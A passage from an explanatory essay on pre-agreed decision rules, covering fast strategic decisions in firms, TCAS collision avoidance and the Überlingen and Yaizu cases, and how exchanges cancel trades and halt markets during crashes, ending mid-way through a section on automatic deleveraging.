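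Other decisions were made only under deadline pressure. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, and his team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting. He quickly came up with another, which nobody had seriously analysed, and adopted it without consulting anyone. At Omicron, when the board pressed for a strategy, the chief executive stopped the consensus meetings and chose a recent idea of his own that he had never discussed within the firm.

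In both cases the deadline produced a decision, but the time before it was wasted. The managers had months to examine the options, and the firm then acted on one they hadn't examined. Many strategic decisions also have no natural deadline, so a team that relies on one may wait indefinitely. The time limit in a pre-agreed rule is more useful because the parties choose it themselves and know from the start who or what will decide when it expires.

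Alpha also shows that giving one person power doesn't ensure speed. Eisenhardt found no link between a team's speed and either how much of the power the chief executive held or how much the team disagreed. An autocrat, like a committee, can put off a decision out of anxiety or for lack of time or information.

### What eight firms can establish

The fast teams had other habits that might explain their speed. They held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow firms, and followed current figures such as orders and cash. Their chief executives relied on experienced advisers. The fast teams also tied big decisions to budgets and schedules, and usually compared several options at once. When Zap's preferred alliance partner withdrew, Zap's chief executive quickly made a deal with the second choice. He also had bank credit and a public share sale in reserve.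 Eisenhardt studied only eight firms, so she couldn't separate the effects of these habits.

The match between procedure and speed is also less impressive than it looks. If four of the eight firms used consensus with qualification and this had nothing to do with speed, the chance that they would be exactly the four fast ones is 1 in 70. That would be strong evidence if Eisenhardt had predicted the match. But she looked for differences between fast and slow firms and then formed her propositions from what she found. Suppose a researcher compares 50 unrelated habits, each found in four firms at random. The chance that at least one of them matches the fast firms exactly is

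$$1 - \left(\tfrac{69}{70}\right)^{50} \approx 51\%.$$

Eisenhardt counted matches and also traced how each dispute ended. But her findings are best treated as well-documented hypotheses, and she presents them as propositions that still need to be tested.

The fast firms did better afterwards. Sales rose by at least 50 per cent at all four, while Neutron went bankrupt and Presidential's sales fell by 30 per cent. But when Eisenhardt studied them, sales were already rising at the fast firms and flat or falling at the slow ones, so success may have made quick decisions easier rather than resulted from them. Omicron is a partial test, because a new chief executive sped up its decisions. Sales then rose by 50 per cent and the firm became profitable. However, the new chief executive also made several other changes that may explain the improvement, and Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance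 tenuous.

### Does deciding faster lead to better results?

Bourgeois and Eisenhardt (1988), in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, linked fast decisions to good performance, but they studied only four firms, all in the same industry. Judge and Miller (1991) looked beyond that industry and found that fast decisions went with higher performance only where markets changed quickly. In every setting they examined, they also confirmed Eisenhardt's finding that teams that compare many options at once decide faster.

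*Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) uses data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Firms that decided faster later had higher growth and profits. Because performance was measured afterwards, it is less likely that success made the firms decide faster, though something else about a well-run firm might make it both fast and profitable.

The person in charge could be one reason some organisations decide faster than others. In a study of 151 firms, *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, Wally and Baum (1994) found that decisions were faster where the chief executive had greater cognitive ability, used intuition more, tolerated risk or was inclined to act. A firm that copies a fast rival's procedure may therefore not match its speed.

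In *Deciding Fast* (2020), Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues report the most detailed test of when speed helps. They surveyed 117 British firms with 50 to 489 employees, asking about one recent decision at each. One senior manager rated the speed of the decision and the market conditions, and another rated how well the decision had turned out, so that one person's enthusiasm could not bias both sets of ratings.

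Across all the firms, the speed of decisions had no detectable link with their quality. But faster decisions were better in fast-changing markets with an average level of opportunity, and in markets that changed at an average pace but were rich in opportunities. Faster decisions were worse in fast-changing markets so hostile that one mistake could ruin the firm.

| Market | Quality of faster decisions | Probability of so strong a link by chance |
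|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing, rich in opportunities | Higher | Less than 0.1% |
| Fast-changing, hostile | Lower | 3% |
| Stable, rich in opportunities | Slightly lower, but uncertain | 8% |
| Stable, hostile | Slightly higher, but uncertain | 39% |

Shepherd and colleagues think the difference depends largely on whether a firm can correct its mistakes. A firm with plenty of money and customers can try again after a failure, but one in a hostile market may not be able to afford a second attempt. If they are right, the reversibility window matters for firms as well as for software.

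The effect is modest. Adding the combined influence of speed and both conditions raised the explained share of variation in quality from 33 to 38 per cent. The survey was also done only once and relied on managers' own judgements, so it can't show that speed caused the difference. According to *Fast and high quality decision making*, a more recent study, there is still little theory on how firms can decide both quickly and well.

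Some evidence suggests that speed can be dangerous. Shepherd and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Forbes in which new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, followed one internet start-up for 19 months. The firm's need for speed came partly from its own earlier emphasis on speed, though managers usually think the market imposes it. The start-up made decisions faster and faster and finally went bankrupt.

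One firm's case can show that such a cycle is possible, but not how common it is or whether slower decisions would have saved the company. It still strengthens the objection that a short decision window is often a choice. Before adopting a rule because there is no time to talk, a company should check whether its own earlier decisions used up the time.

These later findings concern how fast firms decide, not how they end disagreements, so they don't test consensus with qualification. A team could be just as fast with a different procedure.

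### Silence as consent, and a commander named in advance

Some groups have no chief executive to settle disagreements. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit behind many open-source programs, uses a procedure called lazy consensus, in which someone announces a proposal and it goes ahead if nobody objects within a set period.

Lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before the deadline, saves the most time in groups whose members are busy or often away. Suppose a group has ten members, each with a 90 per cent chance of replying before the deadline. If all ten must say yes, a proposal that nobody opposes has only a 35 per cent chance of passing on time. Under lazy consensus, it always passes on time.

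The drawback of lazy consensus is that silence can also mean someone missed the announcement. If only one member knows of a serious flaw and has a 10 per cent chance of missing the deadline, one such proposal in ten will pass on average. Lazy consensus therefore suits changes that are easy to undo. It would be a poor way to approve Besanson's large purchase orders, for which silence means refusal. It is riskier still among software agents, because a crashed agent is also silent.

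Lazy consensus settles only the proposals that nobody opposes. Once somebody objects, the group needs another way to decide, such as holding a vote or letting a named person choose. Without one, it may end up in the same position as Presidential's managers.

In an emergency, even a short wait for objections may be too long. The incident command system, which emergency services use for fires, floods and other disasters, sets in advance who will decide. Suppose one crew needs a narrow bridge to bring in hoses while another needs it to evacuate residents. The incident commander can ask both crews for their views, as Forefront's chief executive did, but doesn't have to wait for their discussion to fail before deciding.

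The crews give up some protection in return, because a commander who decides without asking may not know that the residents' only other road is under water. They also need to be able to reach the commander. If the radio fails and nobody has named a deputy, the two crews have to bargain at the bridge again.

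## How do aircraft settle collision conflicts in seconds, and where has that failed?

An air traffic controller on the ground normally keeps airliners apart. If the controller misses a conflict, the two crews may have less than a minute to avoid each other. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) applies a pre-agreed rule in that time. A computer on each aircraft warns the crew and, if the danger grows, issues an instruction to climb or descend. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon prompted the work that eventually led to TCAS.

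### Choosing opposite directions

TCAS relies on transponders, radio devices that reply automatically to radar signals. Each TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. The system can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or broken.

The unit then estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest. If they are $r$ nautical miles apart and closing at $v$ knots, the time in seconds is

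$$\tau = 3600 \times \frac{r}{v}.$$

Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots are 36 seconds from their closest approach. The collision-avoidance unit makes a similar estimate for altitude and issues an alert only if the aircraft are too close on both measures. The first alert, a traffic advisory, prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. The second, a resolution advisory, gives instructions for avoiding it.

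| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical gap sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 s before | 15 s before | 300 feet |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 s before | 25 s before | 350 feet |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 s before | 35 s before | 600 feet |

Time alone is a poor trigger when aircraft approach each other slowly. At a closing speed of 30 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to only 0.3 miles, so the system also uses a fixed distance of 1.1 miles at cruising altitude. Earlier warnings would give crews more time but would also produce more false alarms. The FAA and the airlines rejected several designs in the 1970s because pilots would have learned to distrust them after frequent false alarms near busy airports.

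To choose between climbing and descending, the unit projects the other aircraft's path and calculates the vertical gap each option would produce. It generally picks the direction with the larger gap, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get the required gap without doing so. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves the required gap.

Two units working separately could both choose to climb, so they exchange messages once a second. A unit that chooses to climb sends a message restricting the other to descending. Usually one unit detects the danger slightly earlier, and the other takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address (an identifying number) reverses its choice.

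TCAS assumes that a pilot will react within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. With 35 seconds' warning, the aircraft moves about 710 feet. If both crews comply, the aircraft end up about 1,420 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, the other can still create more than the required 600 feet of separation. But if one crew does the opposite of what its unit advises, both aircraft climb or both descend, and the gap may disappear.

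### Thirty-six seconds over Überlingen

Two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radar and data stored in one TCAS unit. A Boeing 757 with two pilots on board was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles, and Zurich air traffic control was handling both.

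One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the on-screen warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The work also affected the telephone lines, and controllers in Karlsruhe, who could see the danger, tried eleven times to call him. He was busy with a delayed Airbus and noticed the conflict at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated.

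| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units issue a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
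| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew begins reporting its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet, the Boeing because of TCAS and the Tupolev because of the controller. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the Boeing should have passed several hundred feet below. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't told them to descend first.

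The 36 seconds were too short for negotiation. The controller's first instruction took nearly eight seconds to say, and only one person can usefully speak on a radio frequency at once. Four such messages would have used nearly 32 seconds, and TCAS allows each pilot another five to react. The Boeing's crew could not report their descent for 23 seconds, partly because the frequency was busy and partly because the copilot had left his seat before the first warning. The controller could not have relied on his screen either, because it first showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision.

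The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The pilots could see the Boeing's lights, but at night, at that height and speed, they couldn't judge its altitude or path. More discussion would have given the pilots his mistaken information along with whatever he had right.

### A rule between machines, but not between machine and controller

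The BFU found no fault in either TCAS unit, and the two had issued compatible advisories at the same moment. If both advisories had been in the same direction, the Boeing's unit would have reversed its own, because its hexadecimal address, 894012, is higher than the Tupolev's, 154F38. The failure concerned whether these advisories or the controller's instructions took precedence. Several documents covered that question before the collision, and they contradicted one another.

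| Document | Support for the controller or the pilot's own judgement | Support for TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control | Pilots must follow the advisory unless they invoke emergency authority |
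| Tupolev flight manual | Looking out and obeying the controller are the most important ways to avoid a collision | Manoeuvring against an advisory is forbidden |
| 1998 leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities | None on this point | If the two conflict, the pilot should follow the advisory |

The Tupolev crew's manual therefore prohibited what they did, but it also put the controller first and listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The BFU calls the regulations and instructions "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". Of the five parts of a complete rule, TCAS had a precise trigger and method of selection, but the documents were inconsistent about who could override the result.

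ICAO's rule for controllers had a different weakness. It barred them from contradicting an advisory only after a pilot had reported it. The Zurich controller gave his first instruction before the advisory was issued. He repeated it seven seconds after the advisory, when the crews had had little time to report it and neither had done so.

Clearer documents alone might not have prevented the collision. None of the Tupolev's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, because their airline's simulators didn't have the equipment. The Boeing's captain had practised it the week before. The BFU also lists the controller's late instruction and Zurich's night staffing among the causes.

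### The earlier warning in Japan

A very similar conflict had arisen 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A controller cleared a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to climb through the path of a DC-10 from the same airline. When he realised his mistake, he told the 747's crew to descend. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that as he did so, TCAS told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain could see the other aircraft and thought the controller had taken it into account, so he descended. The DC-10 also descended, as TCAS had advised.

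Both crews swerved at the last moment. The bulletin gives an estimated vertical gap of 130 feet, or about 40 metres, while Fullbrook (2002) reported that the aircraft came within 10 metres. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people, and the sudden movement injured 100 on the 747, nine of them seriously. Investigators calculated that if the 747's crew had followed the advisory, it would have been at about 37,800 feet at the closest point. The DC-10 had started its descent from 37,000 feet, so the aircraft would have passed at least 800 feet apart.

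According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), the investigators' interim report in June 2001 recommended reviewing communication between pilots and controllers, improving controllers' training, and studying how pilots react to collision warnings. None of these sensible recommendations addressed whether a pilot should obey TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. By the time Fullbrook was writing, after the collision over Germany, the Japanese investigators wanted international rules to give TCAS priority over the controller.

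### A clear order of precedence and a way to reverse

ICAO then made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. This makes sense because the two TCAS units coordinate with each other every second, whereas the controller may not know what either has advised. The controller knows about more of the surrounding traffic, but that helps little if one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS.

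Pilots may override an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Regulators' guidance differs on whether they may also depart from it after seeing the other aircraft. The FAA's guidance allows this if the crew have definitely identified the aircraft and can ensure separation. The ACAS II Bulletin tells pilots to follow the advisory even if they think they can see the traffic. The Japanese case supports the stricter wording, because both crews had the other aircraft in sight in excellent visibility and still nearly collided. TCAS also gives way to some other automatic warnings. A ground-proximity alarm, for example, silences the TCAS voice, because avoiding another aircraft doesn't help a crew that is about to hit the ground.

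Engineers also changed what TCAS does when a crew disobeys. The version on the 747 in Japan could not reverse its advisory in that case. The version at Überlingen could reverse some advisories, but the FAA describes a weakness when two aircraft at nearly the same altitude both climbed or both descended and only one crew was complying. Version 7.1, standardised in 2008, detects this pattern and can reverse the advisories. In a case like Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would hear "climb, climb now", and the Tupolev's crew would get an advisory to descend, which they were already doing.

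Because the rule can't make a crew obey, the new logic adjusts its advice to what the aircraft are doing. The FAA thinks this reduces the risk of another such collision. It may still fail if the pattern appears late or the disobedient crew changes course just as the advisories reverse. In a coordinated encounter, TCAS allows only one reversal in response to changes in the aircraft's paths.

Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old wording always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Learmount describes an Airbus pilot who responded by climbing much faster, which led to a near-collision. A rule can select the right action and still fail because the person carrying it out misunderstands the instruction.

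### Compliance and the next system

Pilots still don't always comply. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that crews often didn't fly resolution advisories correctly. Some aircraft also flew there every day with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. Incorrect responses include those that are too slow or too weak, so this finding doesn't mean that crews often manoeuvre in the wrong direction, as the Tupolev's crew did. The FAA reported some years earlier that responses in the wrong direction had become rare, and that most crews who didn't respond could see the other aircraft or were making parallel approaches.

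FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. These estimates depend partly on pilots responding to TCAS instructions as intended, so the real benefit is smaller when they don't.

A newer system, ACAS X, is entering service alongside TCAS. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, it is expected to reduce unnecessary alerts and reversals. It has to work with TCAS version 7.1, because aircraft using the two systems may meet and must still move in opposite directions. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.1 and two variants of ACAS X as the only systems currently mandated in Europe.

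### Why collision avoidance suits a fixed rule

Unlike the battery's two agents, both crews want to avoid a collision. Neither gains by making the other climb, so an arbitrary address is an acceptable tiebreaker. The required manoeuvre is also usually small. Early FAA studies found that 90 per cent of advisories required an altitude change of less than 300 feet, though crews in service often moved much further. When the danger has passed, they return to their assigned altitude.

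Most encounters involve two aircraft, and TCAS uses only vertical manoeuvres, so the main choice is between climbing and descending. With several aircraft, the system looks for one manoeuvre that avoids them all, but this may leave a smaller gap than intended from some of them.

The rule also works best when both aircraft carry the equipment. ICAO required TCAS II on large airliners worldwide from 2003 and on many smaller ones from 2005. But carrying it doesn't ensure that crews know how to use it. Russia did not require TCAS at the time of the Überlingen collision, and the Tupolev's airline fitted it only to aircraft that flew to places where it was compulsory. The instructor in command had made four flights to such places that year.

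## How do financial markets settle disputes between automated trades?

Unlike two crews on a collision course, a buyer and a seller usually want different outcomes, because when a price is far too low, the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses. But an exchange can cancel a trade hours after its computers matched the two orders, whereas a collision can't be undone.

Exchanges have three kinds of rules for when automated trading goes wrong. Halts pause trading so that people can find out what is happening. Cancellation rules determine whether a buyer and seller must honour a trade they have made. Loss-sharing rules determine who pays when a trader owes more than they have.

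### Cancelling trades after the crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Market makers, the firms that commit to quoting prices at all times, had posted those prices only to meet that commitment and never expected to trade at them.

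The exchanges already had a common rule for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2009), which regulates American share trading, had approved it seven months earlier to reduce uncertainty about how different exchanges would treat a trade. According to the order in which the SEC (2010) later approved a replacement, a trade usually had to be at least 3, 5 or 10 per cent away from a reference price to be cancelled, depending on the price of the share. Each exchange could choose its own cut-off above that minimum.

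After the crash, the exchanges decided to cancel trades priced more than 60 per cent away from the pre-crash price. FOW reports that they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities and let many other badly priced trades stand. For a share that had traded at $40 before the fall, the cut-off was $16. Someone who had sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while someone who had sold at $16.10 lost almost $24 a share. Neither seller could have known the cut-off when trading, because the exchanges hadn't yet chosen it. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that choosing it delayed the announcement of the cancellations.

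Not knowing which trades an exchange will cancel can also harm traders who buy during a crash. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 of these shares at $15 as the price falls and sells them at $38 as it recovers, for a profit of $23,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold 1,000 shares that he doesn't own. Replacing them at $40 turns the profit into a loss of $2,000. A cautious trader will therefore stop buying in a crash, which is when sellers most need buyers. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, argued in an agency announcement that clear standards would help traders manage this risk.

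The replacement rule, approved in September 2010 as a trial, set fixed cut-offs for most large disturbances. It worked alongside another new rule, which paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

| Situation | The exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Trading pause, share at $25 or less | 10% |
| Trading pause, share above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
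| Trading pause, share above $50 | 3% |
| No pause, 5 to 19 securities affected | 10% |
| No pause, 20 or more securities affected | 30% |

If a $40 share falls to $36 within five minutes, trading pauses. A few more trades may execute before every exchange has stopped, and the exchanges cancel those at $34.20 or below, which is 5 per cent under $36. A buyer at $35 knows that the trade will stand. A trading program can make this calculation before it sends an order.

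When 20 or more securities were affected without a pause, the exchanges could still choose the reference price and the period to review. Two firms complained that this discretion defeated the purpose. BATS replied that the last sale is sometimes the wrong price to measure from.

Four firms wanted the exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. The buyer in the example would then pay more for the shares but still own them, so the later sale would be covered. Another commenter warned that someone might deliberately cause one more erroneous trade in an unrelated share to trigger the jump from 10 to 30 per cent, which would protect bad trades in all the others. The SEC answered that it would pursue manipulation and adjust the thresholds if they distorted behaviour. Its order describes what regulators and traders expected from greater certainty, but has no data on whether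 more traders kept buying in later crashes.

Other firms said it would be better to prevent such trades than to cancel them. In 2012 the SEC approved a mechanism for this, Limit Up-Limit Down, described in its investor bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The mechanism bars trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

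### Halting the whole market

American exchanges have also had market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, since the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 per cent in a day. The commission that investigated the crash argued that exchanges should plan halts in advance, because markets would otherwise stop through "chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, quotes the commission's argument.

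Under the current rule, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m., so that the market can close normally at four. If the index closes at 6,000 on Monday, anyone can work out overnight that Tuesday's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

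The exchanges have changed these thresholds repeatedly.

| Year adopted | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points, then 12% | 400 points, then 19% | None |
| 1997 | 350 points, about 5.4% | 550 points, about 8.5% | None |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The first version of the rule set its thresholds in points, so it became stricter as share prices rose, although nobody had amended it. By July 1996, a fall of 250 points was only 4.5 per cent. The higher thresholds of 1997 were soon too low as well. On 27 October that year, two halts closed the market for the day after a fall of about 7 per cent, and the SEC's staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified stopping. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds and set them high. In the crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent, just short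 of the first threshold, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds.

### Two tests of the halts

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, the market-wide halt failed to start. A large fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 fell 7.8 per cent, but the official index fell only 5.2 per cent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC staff's summary of the day, attributes the difference to the index taking prices only from the exchange where each company had its main listing. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened there yet, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for them. If half of an index by value has fallen by 8 per cent and the other half is still priced at Friday's close, the index shows a fall of 4 per cent.

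InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 single-share halts, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people buy and sell like shares. Each of these products stopped trading about three times on average, while 80 per cent of all exchange-traded products didn't stop at all.

The halts could separate investments that should have had nearly the same price. *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), published by the SEC, compares three funds that all track the S&P 500. Two of them stayed fairly close to the price of futures on the index. The third stopped twice, and between the two halts the gap between its best buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times the normal size. Across 462 funds in the analysis, 90 had at least one halt. (A covering memo gives 90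 as the number without any, but the breakdown by trading volume shows the reverse.)

This doesn't prove that the halts caused the trouble. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the halts to a surge in trading just as other traders withdrew their offers. Both would have disturbed prices even without a halt. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade body, blamed the rules, which stated when trading should stop but didn't require the exchanges to restart it in the same way.

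Later evidence gives the ICI's complaint some support. In March 2020, some exchanges limited how far a fund's price could jump when trading restarted, and extended the opening auction if the price exceeded the limit. According to the MWCB Working Group, funds on those exchanges were less likely to stop again within 30 minutes than funds on an exchange without this procedure. The two groups of funds may have differed in other ways, but the exchange without the procedure has since adopted it. The company that calculates the S&P 500 also began using prices from all exchanges after 2015.

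The market-wide halt operated four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, but linked markets were slower. Options exchanges let through about 5,000 trades over the four days and then cancelled them. The main futures exchange halted trading manually, about a minute late, after hearing the news on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime, and the exchange cancelled none of them. A trader who bought an option in those seconds and offset the risk with a future could have had the option trade cancelled and still held the future.

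The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the halts permanent, the SEC agreed that they seemed to have done no harm but called the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also tend to swing less as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. The SEC's reading is safer, because four halts in eight days of extraordinary news can't show what would have happened if trading had continued. No fall has ever triggered the 20 per cent threshold.

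### Does a known threshold attract prices?

Because traders know how far the market must fall to trigger a trading halt, they can act before it gets there. Suppose the market is down 6 per cent and a fund plans to sell some shares that day. Selling in a hurry would cost it 0.5 per cent of their value, while being caught in a halt would cost it 2 per cent. If the fund puts the chance of a halt at 10 per cent, waiting costs 0.2 per cent on average, so it waits. At a 50 per cent chance, waiting costs 1 per cent on average, so it sells at once. Its sale pushes the market down and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell.

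Economists call this the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes it to traders' fear that they will be unable to sell once the price reaches the limit. The opposite, a cooling-off effect, occurs when traders become more careful as the price approaches the limit.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like the clearest case of the magnet effect. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when its loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent within about two minutes of trading restarting. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

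The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably part of the problem. After the first halt, sellers knew that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. The Working Group reports a similar suspicion about the American halts of October 1997, when the second threshold was also close to the first and ended the day's trading. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

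Advisers to the SEC cited the Chinese case in 2016 when they suggested raising the first American threshold from 7 to 10 per cent. The Working Group disagreed, because after each halt in March 2020 the index fell further and stopped at a level unrelated to any threshold. That is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns the minutes before a halt, not where prices settle afterwards. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, too soon for anyone to react to it. Better evidence comes from the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), which examined individual trades and quotes from the same month and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. However, the federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their halts work.

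Research on other markets is divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus. It cites one study that observed the magnet effect in Korean shares and another that found prices of US Treasury bond futures tended to turn back from the limit. A study of the Tehran exchange found that institutions contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors. The 2018 paper on China finds that limits on single shares, which existed there long before the 2016 rule, had a cooling-off effect.

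Researchers disagree partly because measurement is difficult. A price close to its limit is usually falling fast already, so heavy selling there could be due to bad news rather than the limit. Researchers have to compare it with an equally steep fall where no limit was near. The rules also differ. A price limit forbids only trades beyond a certain price, while a halt stops all trades. In a computer simulation of mistaken orders, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found the two about equally effective at limiting a fall when their settings matched. It warns that the result may not hold when the halt depends on an index, because traders may hurry to sell as the index nears the threshold.

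### Nickel in London

An exchange can avoid a rush towards a price threshold by not setting one. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) had no set price at which it had to stop the market, but it had broad power to cancel trades when it saw fit.

On Monday 7 March, the price of nickel rose by about two-thirds. Early on Tuesday it doubled again and briefly passed $100,000 a tonne. Firms that had bet on a lower price, above all the Chinese producer Tsingshan, faced enormous losses. The London Metal Exchange (LME) stopped nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and later that day cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Otherwise its clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and collects deposits from both, would have had to demand almost $20 billion from the exchange's members, and the LME feared that several of them would go bankrupt.

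In 2010 the American exchanges chose which trades to cancel by price, whereas the LME chose by time. It cancelled nickel sales made early on Tuesday but upheld sales made at the same price late on Monday. The LME also had a stake in the outcome, because its own clearing house would have had to deal with any member that couldn't pay.

Two of the firms that lost profitable trades, the hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street, sued for about $472 million. The High Court rejected their case in 2023, and the Court of Appeal did the same in 2024. The judges held that the LME's rules allowed the cancellation, that the decision was rational, and that the exchange had no duty to consult the firms that stood to lose from it. Everyone who trades on the exchange, directly or through a broker, does so under its rulebook, so the traders had in effect agreed in advance to let the exchange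 decide, without settling what it would decide.

In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million for poor preparation, not for the cancellation. It was the regulator's first fine for a British investment exchange. The relatively junior staff on duty in the early hours had too little training to recognise a disorderly market and alert their managers. They also didn't understand the purpose of the automatic price bands, a fixed rule that slowed price rises by stopping orders from straying too far from the current price. They suspended the bands, and nickel then rose even faster.

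By the time nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022, the LME had set a limit on daily price moves. Like the American exchanges, it fixed a threshold in advance only after a crisis had shown the problems with choosing one in a hurry.

### When the loser can't pay

When the LME cancelled the nickel trades, it made that morning's winners bear losses that others might have been unable to pay. Many cryptocurrency exchanges have a standing rule for such cases, called automatic deleveraging, under which they close profitable positions to cover a loser's debt.

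These exchanges let people bet on the price of a coin while depositing only a small part of its value. If a trader's losses use up the deposit, the exchange closes the bet. When the price is moving fast, the losses may exceed the deposit before the exchange can close the bet. An insurance fund pays the difference until its money runs out, and then automatic deleveraging begins.

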